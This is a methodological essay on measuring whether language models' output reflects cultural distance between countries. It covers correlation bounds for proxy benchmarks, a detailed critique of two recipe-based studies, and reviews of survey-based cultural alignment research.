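*when is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the exact limits. If the output correlates with the proxy at a, and the proxy correlates with survey distance at b, the correlation r between output and survey distance must satisfy

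ab − √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) ) ≤ r ≤ ab + √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

The proof starts by standardising all three lists to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The output is then a times the proxy plus a remainder, and the survey distance is b times the proxy plus another remainder. Neither remainder correlates with the proxy. The correlation between the output and the survey distance is therefore ab, from their shared dependence on the proxy, plus √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) times the correlation between the remainders, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

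For 0.30 and 0.25, ab is 0.075 and the square root is 0.924, so the correlation between output and survey distance can be anywhere from −0.85 to nearly 1. Other values give these limits:

| Output and proxy | Proxy and survey | Lowest possible | If the remainders are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.85 | 0.08 | nearly 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1 |
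| 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |

If two measures correlate equally with a third, they are guaranteed to correlate positively with each other only if both correlations are above about 0.71. None of the proxies correlates nearly that strongly with survey answers. Methodologists discuss this as a problem of convergent validity, meaning the agreement between different measures of the same thing. *Understanding the impact of convergent validity on research results* (Carlson and Herdman, 2012) examines this problem.

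In the fourth row of the table, output follows a weak proxy very closely, so its correlation with survey distance cannot exceed 0.65. A high score on the proxy test can therefore rule out a strong correlation with survey distance, which is what the researcher cares about.

The extremes are unrealistic. For a correlation of −0.85, the model's output would have to be more alike for countries whose values differ more, once distance is held constant. Without further information, the best guess is the product ab, or 0.075, which would mean that output and survey distance share about half a percent of their variance. A commenter on the post points out that someone who knows what drives the correlations can make a better guess.

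They need to know how the two remainders correlate, which is the partial correlation between output and survey distance with the proxy held constant. If it were between 0.23 and 0.44, the range Arif and colleagues found after removing geography, the correlation in the first row would be between 0.29 and 0.48. But calculating the partial correlation requires survey data, and anyone who has that data doesn't need to rely on the proxy.

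The formula applies to ordinary correlations and to Spearman's rank correlation, which is an ordinary correlation between ranks. The three correlations in the formula must come from the same country pairs. Combining a result for 15 countries with a figure for the proxy from 43 other countries adds another source of error.

### A false pass and a false failure

If a model's output about countries depended only on geographic distance, nearer countries would get more similar output. The output would be similar for China and Pakistan and very different for Australia and the United States, even though Australia and the United States are closer in values than China and Pakistan are.

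A second hypothetical model does not use location, and its output differs between countries exactly as much as people's survey answers do. The table below shows how the two models would score if the correlation between kilometres and survey distance is 0.25. In the lower rows, random noise halves the correlations.

| Model | Correlation with kilometres | Correlation with survey distance |
|---|---|---|
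| Knows only the map | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Follows only values | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Knows only the map, with noise | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Follows only values, with noise | 0.13 | 0.50 |

A test against distance in kilometres ranks the models in the wrong order. With 15 countries and 105 pairs, even the ordinary significance test, which is too lenient, requires a correlation of about 0.19. The noisy map model would almost certainly pass, but that would be a false pass if the claim is about values. The noisy values model would usually fail, although it is much better. Better prompts or more countries would not correct the ranking, because the benchmark causes the error.

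Testing against survey distance ranks the models correctly, but a significant result does not by itself show that a model follows cultural distance. The model that reflects only geography scores 0.25, which could well be significant in a large sample. That score should be compared with how well geography alone correlates with survey distance. In the data of Arif and colleagues, an indicator for whether two countries are in different world regions correlates with survey distance at 0.28, slightly more than distance in kilometres does.

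Gemma's correlation with the survey was also 0.28, so by that measure it did no better than a list of regions. The partial correlation separates the two explanations, because it is 0 for the noisy map model and 0.49 for the noisy values model. Gemma's was 0.23, clearly above what a pure map would give.

Religious distance has a correlation of roughly 0.6 with cultural distance from the United States. If that holds across all country pairs, religious distance would probably produce fewer errors of this kind than kilometres. A model whose output reflects only differences in values would then score about 0.6 on a religious test, but a model whose output reflects only each country's main religion would still get the top score.

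### What a human baseline can repair

A defender of proxy tests could reasonably reply that if material made by people varies with geographic distance and the model's output does not, the model lacks something that people have, even if distance correlates only weakly with survey answers. The human baseline seems to show that the proxy works for this kind of material.

Without a baseline of human writing, a model's failure may only mean that the test can't detect anything, because recipes or stories don't vary with geographic distance no matter who writes them. If people's writing passes the test with the same countries, topics and amount of text, that rules out this explanation and shows that the model's output follows a different pattern from people's.

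A model may fail this test and still track values. People's recipes may follow geographic distance because neighbouring countries grow the same crops. A model that ignored crops but adapted each recipe to local family customs would fail, and the baseline would make the failure look more convincing. It would be correct to conclude that the model's recipes don't follow distance as people's do, but wrong to conclude that the model doesn't track values.

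The baseline is even less informative when a model passes the test. Suppose the distances in people's material and in the model's output both correlate with kilometres at 0.30. By the formula above, the two sets of distances can correlate with each other anywhere from −0.82 to 1, and the best guess is only 0.09. The model could therefore match people's score while getting most country pairs wrong.

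Researchers can avoid proxies such as geographic distance by correlating the distances between countries in the model's output with those in people's writing, pair by pair. If people's recipes for Japan and Peru are more similar than those for Japan and Egypt, the model's should be too. A high correlation means that the model's output varies between countries as people's does, at least in this type of material.

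Two sets of human material won't agree perfectly, so this comparison needs a ceiling. Researchers can estimate it by splitting the human material in half and correlating the distances from the two halves. If the halves correlate at 0.40, a model that correlates at 0.40 with one half matches it as well as the other half does. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) uses a similar reference point for ratings by Chinese and American participants. It compares each person's ratings with the average ratings of models. It also compares them with the average ratings of people from each country, which shows how much similarity to expect between people.

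The direct comparison can support a claim about culture only if people from the countries being compared made the material. A recipe for a "Jamaican" dish on an American website may reflect what Americans think of Jamaica. The model should also not have seen the material in training, or it may be repeating it. If the claim is about values, the human distances must also correlate well with survey distance. Otherwise, that type of material is a poor place to look for values, whatever the model's results.

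A common mistake at this stage is to conclude that the model differs from people because one correlation is significant and the other is not. With 105 country pairs, a correlation of 0.22 for people is significant by the ordinary test and one of 0.16 for the model is not, but the gap of 0.06 could easily be chance. To test the gap, researchers should resample the countries, calculate both correlations each time and check whether the difference between them is reliably above zero.

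### Checklist

- Write down the expected difference, the main benchmark and the measure of output distance before generating any output.
- Include countries on which kilometres and survey answers disagree.
- Use several wordings and two batches per country, and report how well the batches agree.
- Delete country names from the texts, and give each country the same amount of text.
- Report how large the differences between countries are, as well as their correlation with the benchmark.
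- Use survey-based distance for claims about values. If that is impossible, report the proxy's correlation with survey answers and the range the formula gives.
- Resample countries, never pairs, and don't rely on a partial Mantel test to remove spatial patterns.
- Compare the model's score with what kilometres and world regions achieve on their own.
- Correlate the model's distances directly with those from human material, and use two halves of the human material to set the ceiling.

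## A worked case: recipes written by people and by language models

Florian Carichon, Romain Rampa and Golnoosh Farnadi used recipes for such a test in two linked studies. *Crossing Boundaries* collected recipes for the same dishes from different countries and found that the recipes differed slightly more when the countries were further apart. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, from February 2026, had eight language models write recipes for the same dishes and countries, and concluded that the models' recipes do not follow cultural distance as people's do. The human result is probably real, although it is weak evidence about values. The conclusion about the models is less secure, partly because many of the models' scores were so close to the maximum that they could hardly rise with distance.

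### Collecting the human recipes

The human recipes come from *RecipeNLG*, a public collection of 2.2 million recipes. Bień, Gilski and colleagues (2020) combined an older dataset with recipes copied automatically from cooking websites, then removed every recipe whose instructions were not in English.

Carichon and colleagues kept the 135,385 recipes whose titles mentioned a country or nationality. They then picked 500 dishes, each tied to a country of origin, such as Moroccan couscous. Their dataset, GlobalFusion, has two sets of recipes for each dish. The reference set contains recipes from the country of origin, 61 on average. The other set contains variations, such as Jamaican or Thai couscous. Each dish has about 209 variations from about 19 countries, for a total of 104,710 variations across the dataset. Moroccan couscous has 167 reference recipes and 426 variations.

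The variations also include 30% of the recipes from the country of origin, which Carichon and colleagues held out of the reference set. These make up about 7% of all variations and have a distance of 0 on every scale.

A dish's "country of origin" is not always where it comes from. The dataset has 109 recipes for Italian lasagne but 257 for Mexican lasagne, so Mexican lasagne counts as a separate dish whose country of origin is Mexico.

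### Scoring a recipe

All the scores are based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions and 1 for texts with no words in common. Carichon and colleagues kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers, which left about 70 words per recipe. They chose word counts over embeddings so that the measure would not share the faults of the language models they planned to test.

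The divergence is a sum with one term for each word:

contribution of word i = −mᵢ · log₂ mᵢ + ½ · pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ + ½ · qᵢ · log₂ qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the word's share of the reference recipes, qᵢ is its share of the new recipe, and mᵢ is the average of the two. A share of 0 adds nothing. For an invented pair of very short texts, the terms are:

| Word | Share of reference | Share of new recipe | Average | Contribution |
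|---|---|---|---|---|
| couscous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| lamb | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| chicken | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| pineapple | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The divergence is the total, 0.5. A word that occurs in only one text contributes half its share, while a word that occurs in both contributes very little, even if its share differs. If "onion" is 10% of one text and 5% of the other, it adds only 0.006.

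The published formula replaces the two weights of one half with weights proportional to the size of each side. If one recipe had a weight of 1/62 against 61 reference recipes, the divergence could never exceed 0.12, but the average divergences in the 2026 study range from 0.38 to 0.55. The actual calculation therefore seems to have used more similar weights, and anyone reproducing the scores should check them in the code.

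Carichon and colleagues turned the divergence into five measures of novelty:

| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Newness | The share of words that clearly appear or disappear compared with the reference recipes; appearing words get a weight of 0.8 and disappearing words 0.2 |
| Uniqueness | The divergence between the new recipe and the reference recipes pooled together |
| Difference | The share of reference recipes that are further from the new recipe than reference recipes usually are from each other |
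| New surprise | The share of word combinations that never occur in the reference recipes |
| Divergent surprise | For words that occur on both sides, how much the words around them differ |

In one Jamaican recipe in the dataset, for example, the cook brings pineapple and salt to the boil and stirs in the couscous. The word "pineapple" raises newness if no Moroccan recipe mentions it. If some do, but never near the word "couscous", the combination still raises new surprise.

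Most pairs of novelty measures are positively correlated, but uniqueness and divergent surprise correlate at −0.33, so a recipe that scores high on one tends to score low on the other.

### What the human recipes showed

Carichon and colleagues correlated each measure with four distances: the straight-line distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map, kilometres between capitals, and the linguistic and religious distances from Dow's website.

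| Measure | Inglehart–Welzel | Geographic | Linguistic | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newness | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Uniqueness | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Difference | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| New surprise | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Divergent surprise | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Variance explained by the full regression | 5% | 10% | 6% | 15% |

The regression in the last row uses all five measures, plus the recipe's share of new ingredients, its length and the variety of its words.

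Apart from newness, every measure rises with every distance, but the correlations are weak. The highest, between new surprise and religious distance, corresponds to 7.5% of the variance. (An appendix table gives this figure for divergent surprise, but squaring the correlations shows that two rows have been swapped.)

Low correlations are not surprising here, because each observation is one recipe by one cook. If a fifth of the variation in scores lay between the countries' versions of a dish and the rest between individual cooks, averaging ten recipes per country would raise a correlation of 0.27 to about 0.52. Carichon and colleagues give another reasonable explanation, which is that recipes capture only a small part of a culture.

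Other studies of food make the general pattern plausible. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Geography and similarity of regional cuisines in China*, found that neighbouring regions had similar cuisines, and that distance mattered more than climate. This suggests that cuisine depends on contact between neighbours as well as on which crops they can grow. The review *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) reports that a study of 31 European food cultures on Wikipedia found similar culinary practices among neighbours and among countries with similar values.

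Migration produces exceptions, much as it does for values. *Kissing Cuisines* (2016) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the ingredients of 82 cuisines. It found that a wide range of cuisines resemble those of Oceania and attributed this to immigration, which brought other cuisines as well as British cooking.

### Ingredients, religion and values

A recipe can differ from the original because the cook used other ingredients or because the cook did something else with the same ones. Carichon and colleagues separated the two with a mediation analysis, which splits an association into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. For new surprise, the shares that run through new ingredients are:

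| Distance | Share of the association that runs through new ingredients |
|---|---|
| Inglehart–Welzel | 3% |
| Linguistic | 25% |
| Religious | 48% |
| Geographic | 75% |

Ingredients therefore account for most of the link with geographic distance. Nearby countries would show this pattern if they grow and sell similar food, whether or not they share values. In the full regression, which holds new ingredients constant, the coefficient of new surprise for geographic distance becomes slightly negative.

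The survey-based result and the proxy results agree in direction, but the full regression explains the survey-based distance worst. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use recipes to study values. If recipes depended on values alone, a proxy's correlation with recipes should be roughly its correlation with values multiplied by the correlation between values and recipes. Arif and colleagues report a correlation of 0.25 between kilometres and survey distance, so the expected correlation between kilometres and new surprise would be 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.04. The actual figure is 0.20. For religion, the rough correlation of 0.6 on the American scale gives an expected figure of 0.10, but the actual figure is 0.27. Recipes must therefore be related to religion and geography in ways that have little to do with values, at least as the map measures them.

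Religion, by contrast, could account for the whole correlation with values. Religious distance correlates with values at 0.6, so if recipes followed only religious distance, they would correlate with values at about 0.16, the figure in the table. The mediation analysis is some evidence against this explanation, because new ingredients mediate about half of the link with religion but almost none of the link with values. The human recipes may therefore reflect values to some extent, but the evidence is weak.

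The good result for religion also has more than one possible cause. It could come from dietary rules, or from religion standing in for world region. Mexico, Italy and France are among the most common countries of origin in the dataset, and all three are historically Catholic. Religious distance from these countries largely separates Europe and Latin America from the Middle East and most of Asia, and these two groups of regions also differ in staple foods, spices and use of dairy. Repeating the analysis within regions would help separate the two explanations.

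### Do the language and religion scales suit food?

Linguistic distance is a poor measure for recipes. It compares two countries' closest major languages, so it places Mexico next to Spain, though Mexican cooking relies heavily on maize and chillies and Spanish cooking does not. The religious scale is more relevant because religions have rules about food, but its five levels cannot distinguish a rule against pork from a difference in doctrine. Two countries with the same diet but different Christian denominations can be further apart on the scale than two that share a denomination but eat quite differently.

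It is also unclear which version of the scales Carichon and colleagues used. The closest-match items they describe run from 1 to 5, but the published regression coefficients imply an average linguistic distance above 5 and an average religious distance below 1. They may have rescaled the items or used another column of the dataset. Only the second would affect the correlations.

The map covers fewer countries than GlobalFusion, so the survey-based correlations probably come from a smaller set of countries than the geographic ones. This could explain part of the gap between 0.16 and 0.20.

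### Recipes that share a country

The published p-values make even tiny correlations look certain. Newness and uniqueness correlate at 0.098, and the p-value has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point. A p-value this small is possible only if the calculation treated roughly 105,000 recipes as independent observations. With that many observations, any correlation above 0.006 is significant at the 5% level.

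The recipes are far from independent. They fall into about 9,600 combinations of dish and country, and every recipe in a combination has the same four distances. The 500 dishes come from only 54 countries, and a few of those countries supply a large share. The dataset is therefore closer to a few sets of distances, each measured from one country, than to a full set of country pairs.

Carichon and colleagues did not resample by country, but we can estimate how many independent observations each correlation would need to be significant. A correlation of 0.27 needs about 50, so the link between religious distance and new surprise has a good chance of remaining significant after resampling. A correlation of 0.09, the figure for linguistic distance and uniqueness, needs about 475, so the weaker results in the table could easily lose significance. Resampling by country would not solve the problem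 of spatial patterns, which affects recipes as much as survey answers.

A second question is whether recipes differ more and more with distance or only between the country of origin and everywhere else. On average, 23 of the 49 ingredients in a dish's held-out recipes from its country of origin are missing from the reference set, compared with 290 of the 316 in its recipes from other countries. These figures suggest that recipes change sharply as soon as a dish leaves its country, but they are not fully comparable, because a larger set of recipes contains more rare ingredients.

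Such a change could produce the published correlations by itself. Suppose the other countries are 8,000 km away on average, with a standard deviation of 4,000 km, and that a score depends only on whether a recipe comes from the country of origin. If the correlation between the two is 0.4, the score will correlate with distance in kilometres at 0.19, even though Tunisian couscous scores no lower than Jamaican couscous. Recalculating the correlations without the held-out recipes would show whether this explains them.

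### Whose recipes are they?

The human baseline is supposed to show how people adapt a dish to their own culture. Carichon and colleagues prefer recipes to films or novels partly because they think the people who post recipes identify the country of origin themselves. But the country identified in a recipe's title is the dish's, which may not be the cook's. One variation of Moroccan couscous is "One Pan Creamy Thai-Inspired Peanut Chicken Couscous", and a Thai cook seems unlikely to describe their own food as Thai-inspired.

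All the recipes are in English, and many probably come from cooks in the United States and other English-speaking countries. The baseline may therefore show how these cooks imagine Thai or Jamaican food. Carichon and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, mentioning "Indian curry" as a British dish, and say they corrected by hand the cases they noticed.

Outsiders can describe a cuisine considerably differently from how its own people would. *Mining cross-cultural relations from Wikipedia* (2014) found that European language communities describe each other's food cultures very differently, and suggests that the Romanian article on French cuisine might surprise a French reader.

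This changes what the correlations mean, though it doesn't make them false. If English-speaking cooks add jerk seasoning and pineapple to anything they call Jamaican, and make smaller changes for cuisines closer to the original, their changes will increase with cultural distance whether or not Jamaicans cook that way. A language model that doesn't follow this pattern might be worse at representing Jamaican food, or it might have different stereotypes.

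### The same dishes from eight models

For the second study, Carichon and colleagues asked each model for recipes, such as a "traditional" Jamaican version of a dish. They worded the prompts in several ways and used ten keywords, including "traditional", "novel", "surprising" and "authentic". Some prompts added definitions or told the model that it was knowledgeable about the country. All asked for a title, a list of ingredients and instructions in English.

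Carichon and colleagues describe 44 recipes for every country that has a version of a dish. The published totals don't quite match that number, because even the model with the most valid recipes has only about 20 per dish and country. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which removes random variation, so the recipes differ only because the prompts do.

They then scored the models' recipes against the human reference recipes and correlated the scores with the same four distances. They published the models' correlations only as shades of colour, so the comparison has to be in words:

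| Measure | People's correlations | Models' correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Newness | −0.07 to 0.00 | Similar in most models, sometimes slightly stronger |
| Uniqueness | 0.09 to 0.17 | Same direction, much weaker |
| Difference | 0.10 to 0.17 | Reversed, except in the two Gemma models, where they are negligible |
| New surprise | 0.16 to 0.27 | Reversed in all eight models |
| Divergent surprise | 0.06 to 0.15 | Same direction but weaker; reversed in Falcon and Orion |

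Most models matched people only on newness. This is a minor achievement, because the newness of people's recipes hardly changes with distance and, if anything, falls slightly. The models did worst on new surprise and difference, the two measures that follow distance most consistently in the human data.

On uniqueness and divergent surprise, the six models that wrote usable recipes produced larger differences for more distant countries, though to a lesser degree than people did. The summary that the models' recipes do not correlate with cultural distance is therefore too strong. The other two models, Falcon and Orion, often ignored the prompt, and more than 40% of their instructions were too short to be useful, so their results provide little evidence about how a model represents cuisines.

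### Scores near the maximum

Several models scored so close to the maximum of 1 on both difference and new surprise that their scores could barely rise with distance. The ranges below cover the averages for seven creative keywords, such as "novelty" and "originality".

| Model | Average recipe length | Difference | New surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 114 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 199 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.90–0.91 |
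| Gemma 3 27B | 274 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Phi-4 | 303 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 393 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 30B | 425 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Orion 14B | 66 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Falcon 40B | 61 | 0.47–0.56 | 0.46–0.54 |

Qwen3's average difference is at least 0.996 for every keyword, so nearly all its recipes are further from nearly all the human reference recipes than the reference recipes are from each other. If its Tunisian couscous scores 0.99, its Jamaican couscous can't score much higher, however different it is.

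The results by measure fit this explanation fairly well. Uniqueness and divergent surprise are mostly between 0.4 and 0.55, well below the maximum, and their correlations with distance kept the right direction in the six usable models. Difference and new surprise are close to the maximum, and their correlations lost that direction. Gemma 2, whose difference scores are the furthest below the maximum among the six, is also one of the two models whose correlation did not reverse on that measure. However, a maximum can push a correlation towards zero but cannot make it negative, and new surprise reversed even in Gemma 2, so something else must have caused the reversals.

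The scores are high partly because Carichon and colleagues compared the models' recipes with recipes written by people, so any habit of style counts as novelty. A model that always writes "over medium heat until fragrant" will differ from human recipes in every country, including the country of origin. They mention this limitation.

Recipe length probably matters too. Among the six usable models, those that write longer recipes tend to score higher on difference and new surprise. In the human data, longer recipes tend to score higher on divergent surprise (r = 0.56) and lower on uniqueness (r = −0.52).

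### Three explanations for the gap

Carichon and colleagues argue that the models inflate novelty, lose cultural information in their internal layers, and fail to ground their recipes in the right ingredients.

Almost all the models' scores were higher than people's, even for recipes from the dish's own country, which suggests that the models' novelty is inflated. Asking for a "traditional" recipe also gave about the same scores as asking for a "creative" one. Carichon and colleagues infer that the models misunderstand tradition and creativity. They may be right, but style and length would raise the scores for both kinds of prompt, and scores near the maximum would hide any difference between them.

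To study the internal layers, they fed human-written and model-written recipes into each model. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at a given layer into probabilities for words. At five layers, they compared the scores of recipes from the country of origin with the scores of variations. On three of the five measures, the gap was small in the early and middle layers and grew in the later ones, but it grew much less for the model's own recipes than for people's.

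This is weak evidence that the models lose cultural information. The same layers showed a larger gap for human recipes, so the smaller gap for the model's recipes may only mean that those texts differ less. The logit lens is also known to be unreliable in early and middle layers, whose states do not yet convert well into words. Arif and colleagues compared internal states for different countries directly and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.52 with survey distance. Their models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, as did five of the eight models here.

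Mistakes about countries are more convincing evidence. Even when the prompt named a country, 15% to 40% of the countries in the recipe titles were wrong. Models often replaced Taiwan and Japan with China, Spain with Italy or Mexico, and Tunisia with Morocco. Mixing up neighbours blurs the differences between them, but should leave differences between distant regions largely intact. When the prompt named no country, 25% to 50% were wrong, but that figure is harder to interpret because a model that called its lasagne Italian would apparently be marked wrong whenever the dataset's entry was Mexican lasagne.

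In the six usable models' recipes from a dish's own country, 78% to 97% of the ingredients also occurred in human reference recipes, depending on the model and region. The models' recipes contained 67% to 87% of the reference ingredients, whereas people's contained almost all of them. Carichon and colleagues suggest that the models omit the most ingredients for less represented regions. The figures for the Middle East (67% to 72%) and South America (72% to 75%) fit this, but those for Africa (77% to 82%) are similar to Europe's (78% to 80%).

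They also point out that the models rely on the same few ingredients everywhere. "Salt to taste" is in 30% of the 1.3 million generated recipes, onion in 27% and garlic in 23%. People also put onion and garlic in many dishes, so it is hard to know whether this is unusual without the same count for human recipes.

One comparison gave more weight to ingredients that are distinctive of a country. People's variations were still closest to the dish's country of origin, but the models' variations moved towards the country named in the prompt. A model's Jamaican couscous, for example, contained mostly Jamaican ingredients and little of the Moroccan original. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models barely encode countries. They seem to encode which ingredients are typical of Jamaica, but they replace most of the original dish with those ingredients, whereas people would adapt it.

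### A better comparison

Two findings hold up despite these problems. English-language recipes labelled with different countries differ more when the countries have different religions, and the eight models adapted dishes differently from the people who wrote those recipes. The evidence for the second finding is mainly the ingredients and the wrong country names, which do not depend on the maximum of a scale as the correlations do. Neither finding shows that the models fail to track differences in values, because the human recipes track them so weakly.

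Carichon and colleagues could remove much of the uncertainty without new recipes, because they already have each model's version of a dish from its country of origin. Comparing a model's Jamaican couscous recipe with its Moroccan one would cancel out the model's habits of style and most of the effect of length. For each dish, they could then correlate the models' differences with people's, country by country. Splitting the human recipes in half and comparing the halves would give an estimate of the highest agreement one could expect. They have about ten human recipes per dish and country, enough for a rough estimate when averaged over 500 dishes.

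The other limitation is that all eight models have openly available weights and none was among the strongest models of 2026. The newest, Qwen3, dates from July 2025. Carichon and colleagues found that larger and newer models in their sample did no better, and suggest that current ways of scaling and training models do not account for cultural diversity. But the newer versions of Gemma and Qwen also wrote longer recipes and scored closer to the maximum, so these measures would not have shown an improvement. A stronger model tested in the same way could easily get the same result, even if it had far more knowledge of Jamaican food.

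## What other tests of language models have found

Most other studies compare language models with survey answers instead of with geographic or linguistic distance, so they are better evidence about values than the recipe studies. They find that models hold some information about which countries have similar values, and that geography explains only part of this information. They also find that models tend to answer like people in rich Western countries when the prompt names no country. Researchers describe both findings as results about cultural alignment, but a model can do well in one of these respects and badly in the other.

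### Distances between countries inside a model

Arif and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models' internal states reflect more than geography. They gave each country a profile of 35 numbers, made up of its average answers to 33 WVS questions and its two scores on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They then compared, across 903 country pairs, the distances between these profiles with the distances between each model's internal states.

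| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with survey distance | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| After removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Share of the correlation that remains | 74% | 82% | 85% |
| After removing geography, at the layer that best matches the survey | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Average distance within world regions, divided by distance between regions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

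Most of the match with the survey remains after removing geography. In all three models, two countries in the same region are 19% to 28% closer than two countries in different regions, which leaves a lot of variation that region doesn't explain. Qwen matches the survey clearly better than the other two models at the layers that Arif and colleagues fixed in advance, but the three are about equal at their best layers. The ranking of the models is therefore much less certain than the finding that all of them match the survey to some extent.

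The match has another possible explanation. A model's internal state for each country is an average over scenarios about that country's customs, taken from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to social norms. If the scenarios for Japan and South Korea both involve deference to elders, a model could have similar internal states for the two countries even if their names had no effect on it. The same scenarios could also explain why the models agree with each other so well (0.70 to 0.86), which Arif and colleagues attribute to similar training text. They also measure how much a model's state changes when the prompt names the country. Comparing those changes with the survey would remove most of this problem.

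A model can also give bad advice even when its internal distances between countries are good. When the prompt named only the country, 58% of Llama's free-text answers matched the documented custom. Adding a false claim about the custom lowered this to 18%. One such claim, for example, reversed Llama's answer that guests in Sweden can politely decline a second helping. The distances between countries in Llama's internal states hardly changed (r = 0.96 between the two conditions), so a test of those distances would have missed the failure.

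Arif and colleagues used only English prompts, so their results can't separate geography from language. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) separated the two for 81 languages, using two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. For each language, they ranked pairs of 196 basic concepts by how similar the model's representations of the two concepts were. They then measured how much the rankings differed between languages, and put geographic distance and word-list distance (ASJP) in the same regression.

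Less closely related languages differed more in all four groups of concepts and in both models. Geographic distance had a consistent effect only on the group that Wang and colleagues call socio-cultural, where an increase of one standard deviation raised the difference by 0.011 in mBERT and 0.008 in XLM-R. The same increase in linguistic distance raised it by 0.016 to 0.026 across the four groups. These effects are small relative to the measure's average of about 0.9.

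The socio-cultural group also includes colours, numerals and time, so the result is weak evidence about values. Part of the language effect may come from spelling, because these models split words into pieces that several languages share. Researchers who compare output in different languages should still control for both geographic and linguistic distance, because controlling for geography alone would leave the effect of language in place.

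### Whose answers models give by default

The best-known studies asked models survey questions without naming a country. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's models with those of people around the world. The similarity was lower for countries more culturally distant from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations (r = −0.70).

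This correlation shows whose answers a model gives by default, but not how much it knows about other countries. A model that always gave the average American's answers would score close to −1 against distance from the United States, because its distance from each country would be that country's distance from the United States. A model that knew every country's answers would get the same score if it gave the American ones whenever the prompt named no country.

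In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to five OpenAI models and compared the answers with surveys from 107 countries and territories. By default, GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's (a distance of 0.20 on the map) and furthest from Jordan's (4.10). When the prompt told it to answer as someone from a particular country, its average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

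Distances for individual countries and territories changed widely in both directions, which the average doesn't show. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43 and from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. Naming the country improved the match for only 71% of countries and territories. A default close to Finland is therefore not evidence that the model can describe Finns.

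In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five open-weight models and found that naming the country affected them too. They also used software to search for better prompts, and the prompts it found beat handwritten ones in most settings. Because the software optimised the prompts to reduce the distance from the survey answers, the improvement may not extend to other questions.

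### Newer models and change over time

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, which suits this purpose better than asking for one person's answer. They placed the estimates on their own version of the Inglehart–Welzel map, where the average country is 0.40 from the centre, so their distances are not comparable with those of Tao and colleagues.

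The models' average error ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen when the prompt named the country, and from 0.49 to 0.62 when it didn't. So these models can describe many countries fairly accurately, whatever their defaults are. Some still understated the differences between countries. Claude's answers spread countries only 65% as widely as the survey did on the axis from traditional to secular values, and Qwen's spread them 77% as widely on the axis from survival to self-expression.

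The models were worse at reproducing changes in values over time. Claude's answers best matched surveys that were on average 7.0 years older than the latest one, and Gemini's best matched surveys 4.5 years older. Adding the year to the prompt hardly helped. In the ten countries whose values moved in a clear direction, the models reproduced a median of 45% to 68% of the movement. Six countries had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of the 24 combinations of country and model.

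The survey year can affect a comparison between models. Gemini matched the latest survey better than any earlier one for 57% of countries, but Claude did so for only 36%, so an older benchmark would tend to favour Claude.

### What people consider important about their culture

In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) compared three models' responses about nine countries with what people in those countries consider most important about their own culture. An AI system sorted people's free-text answers into categories such as cuisine, customs and religious rituals. The researchers then collected 425 responses about each country from each model and counted how often each of 11 categories appeared.

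GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched people's priorities less closely in countries culturally farther from the United States, as measured by CFST. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend. With only nine countries, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the prompts and labelled all the responses, including its own, which may have biased the results in its favour.

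The models tended to mention every category, while people concentrated on a few. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of people's answers on average. This difference could create part of the trend even if the models had no information about the countries. A model that gave all 11 categories equal weight everywhere would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with people's answers in Brazil, 0.68 in France, 0.54 in India and 0.50 in Japan. But the similarity would be only 0.52 in Mexico, despite its small cultural distance from the United States.

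The same problem affects MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues' finding that the three models' errors correlate at about 0.97. They took this as evidence of a bias in how developers train models. An error here is the model's share for a category minus people's share. If all the models give nearly equal weight to every category, their errors will be almost identical, because the researchers subtract the same human answers each time. The flaw the models share may be little more than a tendency to write long, encyclopaedic answers.

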